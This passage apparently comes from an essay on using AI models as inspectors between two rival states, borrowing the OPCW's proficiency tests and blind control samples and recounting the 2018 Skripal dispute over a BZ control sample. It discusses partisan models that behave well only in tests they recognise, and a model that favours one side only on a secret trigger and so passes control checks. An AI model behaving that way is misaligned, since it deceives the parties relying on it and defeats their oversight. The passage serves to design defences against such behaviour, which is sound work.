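Chemical-weapons inspectors face a similar problem when they send a sample for analysis, because the laboratories belong to particular countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) splits the sample and sends portions to at least two laboratories it has designated in advance. The inspected state may also keep a portion, so it can run its own analysis if it doubts the result.

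To earn its designation, a laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests on samples whose contents the OPCW does not disclose. To stay fully designated, it needs at least two A grades and a B in its last three tests, and it fails a test if it reports a chemical that is not there. The two sides could set similar tests for their inspectors, with new cases each year, and suspend the vote of any model that fell below the pass mark. This would remove the weak models that can make a majority vote worse than the best model's judgment alone.

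A partisan model could still behave well in a test that it recognised. The OPCW reduces this risk in real investigations by sending laboratories blank and control samples along with the real one, without telling them which is which. A and B could likewise have a neutral party prepare control archives that resemble the host's records and mix them with the real archive. If five of the controls contained violations, an honest inspector that catches 90% of violations would miss all five only once in 100,000 times. A model that always cleared A would therefore be easy to detect, but one that did so only in response to a secret trigger would still pass.

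Control samples can also cause disputes. In 2018, after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, the OPCW's laboratories analysed samples from the city. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical weapon, BZ. The OPCW replied that a BZ precursor had been in a control sample it had prepared itself. A neutral party working for A and B could publish a commitment to its list of controls before each inspection and reveal the list if either state challenged the result. That would show which files it had planted, but the inspectors could still disagree about whether a real file described a violation, because they have no reference for the purpose of a training run like the known samples chemists use to identify a substance.
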